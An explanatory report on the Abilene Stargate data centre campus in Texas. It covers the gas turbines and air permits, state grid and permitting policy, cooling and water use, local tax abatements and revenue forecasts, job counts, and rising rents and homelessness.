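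Crusoe replied that it takes "quality-of-life concerns seriously" and its investments are paying for fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements in Abilene. Garcia said the developers had never contacted her family. She saw the dust, traffic and litter herself, but the effect on her health is harder to judge because Floodlight reported permitted emissions, not measurements of the air at her house.

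### The 41 new turbines

| | Existing plant | Proposed expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 10 | 41 |
| Gas capacity | 360.5 MW | 1,330 MW |
| Diesel generators | 62 | 18 |
| Greenhouse gases allowed per year | Over 1.6 million tons | Nearly 6.8 million tons |
| Type of air permit | Minor | Major |
| Status in early December 2026 | Built | Draft permit |

TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* says only that the new equipment would power "data center buildings" on the site. The most likely customer is the adjoining Microsoft site, where Crusoe plans a 900 MW power plant. Crusoe is the applicant, whereas the existing plant has belonged since June 2025 to a separate body, the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. Global Energy Monitor also lists a planned start in 2027, the year Microsoft's buildings are due to open.

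This doesn't explain why Crusoe wants 1,330 MW. A data centre that relies on its own turbines needs some in reserve, which could account for the difference. Some of the power could also be for OpenAI's campus. When Crusoe applied, it was still planning the expansion for OpenAI. Floodlight counts all 41 turbines as part of Stargate, but if they are for Microsoft, the extra emissions have little to do with OpenAI's computing.

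Estimates of the other pollutants differ. The figures in TCEQ's summary add up to about 3,100 tons a year, including 760 tons of nitrogen oxides, which can cause severe respiratory illness. Deceleration's *Abilene Longhorn Data Center Public Hearing Called for Dec. 21* (2026) gives just over 1,600 tons. Crusoe may have revised its plans during the review, or the two totals may cover different pollutants. The new turbines would have catalysts to remove some of the pollution.

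TCEQ announced on 20 November that it would hold a public meeting on the draft permit in Abilene on 21 December. Guerra had earlier called approval "a foregone conclusion".

### What Texas has changed

Texas has tightened its rules on data centres since 2025, but mostly for those that are not yet connected. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, lets ERCOT cut off power during emergencies to customers that use more than 75 MW, according to The Austin Chronicle. The cut-off rules cover loads connected after 31 December 2025. Two of Abilene's buildings were running by then and six were not, so it is unclear how far the rules apply to the campus.

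A rule from July 2026 is more likely to affect a running site. It requires large data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage or frequency, according to Data Center Frontier's *Texas Tightens Oversight of Data Center Development*. If a gigawatt of demand disappears at once, power plants suddenly produce too much, which can worsen the disturbance. ERCOT can disconnect a data centre that poses an immediate risk to the grid.

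On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection, and said none could move forward until the audit was complete. ERCOT had requests for about 474 GW, more than five times its record peak demand, and about 90% of this was for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Developers must disclose information including their cooling technology and expected power and water use. In June Abbott had told regulators to make data centres pay for the grid equipment they need, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026).

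The audit order does not affect data centres that are already operating, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. But the order could have delayed any part of Abilene's 1 GW connection that lacked approval in August.

In September Abbott also told TCEQ to pause permits for data-centre projects. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) found no approvals of gas plants for data centres for almost two months. Other permitting seems to have continued. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that the groups FracTracker and Public Citizen counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order.

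Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a longer pause until the state had stricter rules. On 16 November, while he was still in office, TCEQ began approving permits again. Public Citizen complained in *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) that the agency had not told the public, and Foxhall (2026) reported the change the next day in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*.

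Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. She told Fox News on 19 November that she cannot stop data centres that already have their permits, as Thomas reported the next day. A new pause would therefore probably not affect the existing turbines at Abilene. It could stop the other 41, unless TCEQ issues their permit in the 29 days between the public meeting and her first day in office.

### How the cooling works

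At Abilene, water in sealed pipes absorbs the chips' heat and carries it to outdoor chillers, which cool the water and send it back. This closed loop loses very little water, but the chillers still have to release the heat. Some types use cooling towers that evaporate large amounts of water. Others blow air over hot coils, like the outdoor unit of an air conditioner.

The Abilene campus almost certainly has air-cooled chillers, judging by the fan units in Epoch AI's satellite images, and Oracle describes the cooling system as non-evaporative. *Thirsty Data*, Gamarra's presentation for the non-profit Houston Advanced Research Center (HARC), gives the highest estimate of the site's water use, but it assumes evaporative cooling.

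| Source | Gallons | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About 101,000 a year | Upkeep of the cooling systems in eight buildings, at 12,625 gallons each |
| Abilene's water utility | 8 million, once | The first fill |
| HARC, low case | 0.6–1.3 billion a year | Chillers cooled by a mix of water and air |
| HARC, high case | 4.9–7.6 billion a year | Water-cooled chillers |

HARC's high case would be implausible even for a site with cooling towers. The Texas Tribune reported that the city uses an average of 22 million gallons a day, or about 8 billion a year, so by HARC's estimates the campus would need 60% to 95% as much water as the whole city. Evaporating about 390 gallons of water removes one MWh of heat, so if the campus drew 1,200 MW all year and removed all the heat this way, it would evaporate about 4.1 billion gallons. Cooling towers also discharge some water to stop salt building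 up, which could bring the total into the lower part of HARC's range, but hardly to the top.

HARC's average for data centres, 95 gallons per MWh, would give a much lower figure of about 0.69 billion gallons for a year at a constant 824 MW. That average includes sites that evaporate water, so the figure is still probably far too high for Abilene.

Oracle's annual figure of 101,000 gallons probably understates total water use, because it covers only "cooling system maintenance and quality purposes". One American household uses about that much in a year. Even 100 employees using 10 gallons each per working day would need more than twice as much for taps and toilets. Jeremiah Bihl of the city's water utility told the Tribune that the cooling system would also need draining and refilling from time to time. A single refill of 8 million gallons would equal 79 years of water use at Oracle's figure.

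The size of the first fill is also a little uncertain. The Austin Chronicle had earlier reported about 1 million gallons, which may have been the amount for one building. Margaret Cook of HARC told the paper that it was impossible to keep reusing the same water because it "always gets warmer". That would be true without chillers, but chillers use extra electricity to cool the water again. Her doubt that the loop needs almost no new water is better supported, since Bihl could not say how much it would need or how often.

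The campus's water use is unlikely to noticeably affect Abilene's reservoirs. The first fill took about as much water as the city normally uses in nine hours, and even a few million gallons a year would be less than 0.1% of the city's annual use.

### Water used elsewhere, and the missing meter readings

Many power plants evaporate water to cool their steam. HARC estimates that generating electricity for Texas data centres used 15 billion gallons in 2025, when their demand was about 9,600 MW. At that rate, a 1,200 MW campus would account for about 1.9 billion gallons a year, thousands of times Oracle's figure for the site itself. This rough estimate is probably too high if Abilene gets more wind power than the average data centre, since wind turbines need almost no water. The grid's power plants are also spread across Texas, so most of this water would not come from Abilene's reservoirs.

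Meter readings would show how much water the campus itself uses, but neither the companies nor the city appears to have published any. In 2024 the Texas Water Development Board asked nearly 70 data centres how much water they used, and only a third replied, although the law required them to. The maximum fine for not replying is $500, according to The Texas Tribune.

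## What did Abilene and Taylor County give, and what have they received?

Abilene agreed to waive 85% of its property tax on the campus, and Taylor County seems to have waived 80%. The DCOA expects the remaining tax to bring the city $22.6 million a year and the county $18 million, but neither government appears to have published how much it has collected. The clearest gain so far is in sales tax revenue, and the clearest drawback is that rents have risen steeply since thousands of construction workers arrived.

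### How a tax abatement works

Texas has no state property tax. Cities, counties, school districts and other local bodies each set a rate, and property owners pay the total. A data centre's taxable property includes its servers, generators and cooling equipment as well as the land and buildings, according to Compute Law Blog.

Under Chapter 312 of the Texas Tax Code, a city, county or special district can agree to waive up to 100% of the property tax on new investment for up to ten years, which is called a tax abatement. The city or county must first designate the land as a reinvestment zone, a step Lakelander (2026) reported for a data centre in Hill County. School districts can't grant these abatements, so Abilene's schools can tax the campus on its full value.

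Abilene's tax rate in July 2025 was $0.7607 per $100 of value, according to *City Council Proposes 2026 Budget and Adjusts Property Tax Rates* (2025), a machine-written summary of a council workshop. For $1 billion of taxable value, that means:

- without an abatement: $1 billion × 0.7607% = $7.61 million a year
- with 85% waived: $7.61 million × 15% = $1.14 million a year

The owner saves $6.47 million a year. The summary gives the following year's proposed rate as $0.7506, while *City Council Proposes 2026 Budget Featuring Tax Rate Increase and Service Funding* gives $0.7675. Either rate would change the reduced bill by only $10,000 to $15,000.

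### The Abilene terms

Crusoe had to invest at least $2.4 billion to get the 85% tax break, and planned to invest $3.5 billion, according to Best of AI's *Crusoe's Project Stargate data center tax break in Abilene, Texas* (2025), a summary of a Business Insider report. *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City* (Chow, 2026) describes somewhat stricter conditions in agreements that TIME reviewed: over $3 billion of investment and more than 400 employees paid $57,600 a year. The council approved several agreements during 2025, so both accounts may be right.

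The $2.4 billion investment condition was easy to meet, because Crusoe's partners arranged $15 billion for construction alone. In 2021, Lancium had promised the same $2.4 billion for its Bitcoin site.

Save Abilene's *Our City. Not Their Server Farm*, a campaign site that draws on press reports, says the county also waived 85%. But The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) implies 80%. The economic consultancy used project information from the DCOA, and its tables put the campus's market value at about $16.4 billion, of which the city could tax $2.46 billion (15%) and the county $3.28 billion (20%).

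On 28 August 2025 the council approved 14 agreements that split the deal by building. They did not change the percentage, length, or job and investment requirements, according to *City Council approves 14 tax abatement agreements for development projects* (2025), another machine-written summary. It lists two ten-year agreements for "Building 112", evidently a mishearing of Buildings 1 and 2, and two more for Buildings 3 through 8. This makes 14 if each of those six buildings has its own pair. The council also removed all eight buildings from Lancium's original agreements and made clear that tenants would not be penalised for a developer's default.

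The summary doesn't explain why the agreements come in pairs. They could cover different companies or types of property, or they could run one after the other for a total of 20 years. Consecutive agreements would fit the DCOA's forecast of level annual revenue over 20 years, because the city's revenue from a campus of constant value would rise more than sixfold if the abatement ended after ten years.

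### A quiet vote

The council laid the groundwork for the 85% break with a unanimous vote at a special meeting in February 2025. Save Abilene, citing Texas Monthly and council records, says few people came and only two members of the public spoke, one of whom, Samuel Garcia, opposed the project. It also says few residents knew about the deal until it was nearly final.

President Trump had announced Stargate only weeks earlier, so the project was already public. The tax terms were much less prominent, and the DCOA's June 2024 announcement of larger agreements did not name the new customer.

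### Testing the revenue forecast

The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) forecasts $22.6 million a year for the city and $18.0 million for the county, for 20 years. These sums equal 32% of the city's budgeted property tax revenue in fiscal 2025 and 25% of the county's.

The county figure matches Perryman's estimate of the tax on the campus itself. The city figure of $22.6 million is higher than Perryman's $18.6 million, even after Perryman adds tax on the new homes and shops it expects to follow, which brings its estimate to $21.6 million. At the 2025 tax rate, the city figure implies a campus worth about $19.8 billion. That is far below the DCOA's own investment figure of $47 billion, so the forecast may look cautious.

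Most of this value is in equipment, which loses value quickly. In filings with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, the estimated cost is $292 million for Building 3 and $384 million for the interior of Building 4. If all eight buildings cost about as much, their shells and interiors come to $5.4 billion, a third of Perryman's valuation. Perryman gives revenue "at maturity" in 2024 dollars, with no year-by-year depreciation.

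The forecast works reasonably well as an average if Oracle keeps replacing its chips. Epoch AI's estimate implies about $21 billion of computing equipment. If that equipment lost its value evenly over five years and Oracle then replaced it at the same price, it would be worth about $10.5 billion on average. Adding the buildings gives $15.9 billion, or $18 million a year for the city. Without new chips, the buildings alone would bring in about $6 million a year. McPhate (2026) reports in *Denton starts planning out $2.22B budget* that Denton, another Texas city with data centres, has warned that its extra revenue from business equipment may not last.

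Property tax receipts are probably still small. Save Abilene says Oracle formally protested a $200 million valuation. Even at that value, 15% of the city's tax would be only about $228,000. Texas values property as it stands on 1 January, so an early valuation would exclude most of the chips. The 2026 bills should be the first to include several working buildings, and owners generally have until the end of January 2027 to pay them.

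Oracle more recently estimated $30 million a year for Abilene, but that seems to include money from the influx of workers, so it does not simply update the DCOA's property tax figure. The DCOA also advertises an economic impact of over $4 billion in 20 years, which measures local economic activity, not public revenue. Save Abilene says the DCOA refused to tell journalists how it calculated the figure.

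### The schools' share

Perryman forecasts that the schools will gain the most, with $166.7 million a year for the Abilene Independent School District (ISD) compared with about $42 million for the city and county combined. The district's total property tax in 2024 was $61.5 million. An Abilene ISD presentation put the district's taxable value at about $6.29 billion for fiscal 2026, so a $16.4 billion campus would more than triple its tax base.

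The district will not keep most of this. Texas calculates how much each district should have to run its schools, based largely on the number and needs of its pupils. Local tax revenue counts towards that amount and the state pays the rest. When local revenue rises, state aid falls, and a district that collects more than the set amount has to send the excess to the state. Texas also makes districts lower their operating tax rates as property values grow. Perryman's total allows for the abatements but not for these rules.

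The state does not take the excess from taxes that repay school bonds, so a larger tax base lets the district borrow more for buildings without raising its rate. The superintendent, John Kuhn, made this narrower case in the DCOA's TEDC application, saying the projects could lower average school taxes and provide "the bond capacity needed to modernize our schools". The benefit is real but probably worth much less than $166.7 million a year.

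### Would the campus have come anyway?

At Perryman's values, the city is waiving about $106 million a year in taxes and the county $72 million. In six years, that would exceed the $1 billion that *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers* (Cobler and Keemahill, 2026) found in 53 local agreements across Texas. El Paso and Fort Worth account for over $800 million of that $1 billion, according to Planetizen's reprint of the analysis, *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers* (2026), so the total almost certainly leaves out most of the taxes waived in Abilene. Cobler and Keemahill said the total was likely an undercount because data centres often use shell companies to hide their identity in public documents.

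Officials argue that this money was never available. Council member Brian Yates said of one tax break that the choice was "between $4 million or zero", not between $12 million and $4 million. Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies business incentives, doubts that data centres would go elsewhere without abatements. He told TIME that the centres may bring some fiscal benefits but that the industry vastly overstates them.

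Nathan Jensen, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told Texas Monthly that a city in need of tax revenue probably shouldn't give an 85% abatement, and that data centres bring "very few permanent jobs". Crusoe and Oracle reply that even the reduced tax could equal up to a third of the city's property tax budget.

Whether the abatement raised local revenue depends on how likely the companies were to build at Abilene without it. If waiving 85% of the tax guarantees the campus, the city collects 15% of the full amount, whereas if it refuses, it collects either everything or nothing. Counting city revenue alone, refusing therefore has the higher expected return if the chance that the companies build anyway is above 15%. Including county and school taxes raises that threshold to about 53%, because the schools' tax is not abated and they would collect none of it if the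 campus were not built. The real threshold for local budgets is between the two, since the state takes back much of the school money.

The last six buildings would probably have had a well over 15% chance of going ahead in Abilene without the waivers. Work on the first two had begun, the site had a grid connection, and the companies were in a great hurry. Ten years of both waivers would be worth about $1.8 billion, roughly the cost of leaving the campus's computing equipment idle for five months, and preparing a new site could easily have taken longer than that. A smaller discount might have been enough, but refusing any discount would have been risky, because Oracle soon found other sites for OpenAI, including one in the next county.

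Some Texas counties use tax abatements to negotiate non-financial conditions with developers. RFD-TV's *Texas County Uses Tax Incentives to Steer Data Center Development* describes commissioners who wanted a developer to use air cooling and generate its own power, and had little other leverage. Public Citizen would rather give counties the authority to regulate data centres directly. The need for leverage is a weaker defence of abatements in Abilene, because Texas cities already have zoning powers and the city had annexed the site. None of the city's reported abatement conditions concern water or power.

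### The state's sales tax exemption

Texas also exempts large data centres from state sales tax on equipment, construction and electricity. A site qualifies if it is larger than 250,000 square feet and brings $500 million of investment and 40 jobs, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Incentives Face Scrutiny in Texas*. Each building at Abilene is about twice the minimum size.

This exemption could be worth more than the local abatements. At the state rate of 6.25%, the tax on $21 billion of computing equipment would be about $1.3 billion. Neither Oracle nor the state appears to have said how much of the equipment is exempt. Across all data centres, Texas will forgo at least $1.3 billion in tax in 2026, up from just over $150 million in 2023, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

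The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in July that the industry says the exemption attracts projects that repay the state through jobs and local taxes. Public Citizen told legislators that the exemption was unnecessary. In June Governor Abbott, who had worked to attract data centres, called on the legislature to repeal it in 2027. The political scientist Cal Jillson said in FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance* that Abbott was trying to protect other Republicans from a backlash. Repeal would probably come too late for the state to tax the first chips at Abilene, but it could allow the state to tax their replacements.

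### Counting the jobs

| Jobs | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | DCOA, 2021 | Full-time jobs in the Bitcoin plan |
| 100 | DCOA, in its TEDC application, 2025 | Direct jobs in the first two AI buildings |
| 357 | Save Abilene, undated | Permanent jobs that Crusoe must create |
| 400 | DCOA, 2025 | At least 50 in each of eight buildings |
| 1,000 | Oracle, August 2026 | Long-term jobs once the project is complete |
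| Nearly 1,700 | Oracle, September 2025 | On-site jobs, including the expansion OpenAI later dropped |
| About 2,350 | Perryman, February 2025 | Permanent jobs across the Abilene area, including those at suppliers and shops |

The figure of 357 may be the sum of the 57 jobs from 2021 and 50 for each of the six later buildings. Oracle's 2026 estimate may be lower because it no longer counts the expansion, which is now Microsoft's.

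The requirement of about 400 jobs is small compared with the tax break. Based on Perryman's values, the city and county waive about $445,000 a year in taxes for each required job, almost eight times the required salary. Abilene still required more jobs than most places. The 53 agreements in Cobler and Keemahill's analysis guarantee a total of only 465 jobs, and about half guarantee none.

Construction employs far more people. Oracle counted more than 6,400 workers on site each day in September 2025, and the number later reached 9,000. These jobs are temporary, and many of the workers came from other states.

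### Rents and homelessness

The average rent in Abilene was almost $2,600 a month in August 2026, up nearly 50% in a year and higher than in Austin. These Zillow figures appear in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026), an investigation for the public radio station KUT. Chow reported $2,395 in February, $1,000 more than a year before. Zillow's averages come from advertised homes, so many existing tenants probably pay less, at least until their leases end. One tenant told KUT that his landlord had declined to renew his lease in order to turn the house into a $7,000-a-month Airbnb.

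Poorer residents have been hit hardest. Mike Prado, a case manager at the Hope Haven shelter, said that some families he helps can spend no more than $1,020 a month, including bills, on a one-bedroom home, and that he can't find one at that price. It used to take him just over a month to house someone and can now take six months. Gene Reed, head of the Abilene Housing Authority, told TIME that the share of people who find a home within 90 days of getting a housing voucher had fallen from 80% to about 50%.

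Prado now sees families with children at the shelter, which was rare before. The director of the local Habitat for Humanity said families had also begun to appear in homeless encampments after landlords doubled their rent. Some data-centre workers have slept in their cars. The accounts of evictions come from people who work with those affected, not from court figures, so it is unclear how much evictions have increased. Abilene Christian University said in June that over 100 incoming students had nowhere to live, and planned to reopen a hall it had meant to demolish.

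The campus is very likely a major cause of the housing shortage, though not the only one. Its 9,000 workers equal about 7% of the city's population, and rents rose steeply just as they were arriving. But Reed said the city already lacked about 5,600 homes. Abilene also has three universities and an Air Force base, and other data centres are being built in nearby counties. Prado told KUT he was not sure the data centre was to blame.

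At a public meeting in September, a Google representative said the company had given $50,000 to help with homelessness in Abilene, and the audience objected loudly that this was far too little (Carrigan, 2026). Carrigan also reported that the city has sped up housing approvals and allowed several new RV parks. The city has approved a 1,000-home project too, but building is slower than it was, partly because data centres compete for electricians. Gene Lantrip, a local builder, told The Texas Tribune that each house now takes two months longer.

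### Busy shops and busy roads

The city's sales tax revenue in 2025 was 40% above the average of the previous four years, according to Doug Peters, head of the Abilene Chamber of Commerce. Perryman put 2024 revenue at $32.9 million, so the increase over that year was perhaps $10 million. Most of that increase may disappear when the construction workers leave, because Perryman expects the finished campus to add only $2.5 million a year in sales tax for the city.

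Misty Mayo of the DCOA said in Oracle's *‘Mid-Sized and Mighty’* (2026) that hotels were full and that a friend with a small taxi business had rented six more cars to keep up with demand. KUT found that a downtown brewery had many new customers from the data centre, but staff at a theatre, a coffee shop and a delicatessen there had seen no increase. A bookshop owner said downtown had begun to recover long before the campus.

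Residents complain of morning traffic jams, roads damaged by trucks, and extra demand for medical care from the workforce. Neither KUT nor TIME gives a cost for these problems, and Perryman's forecasts don't subtract them from the tax revenue. TIME reported that the city needed $110 million of street repairs and had budgeted $7 million. If the DCOA's forecast is right, the city's share of the campus's property tax would pay for the repairs in about five years, provided the council spent it on nothing else.
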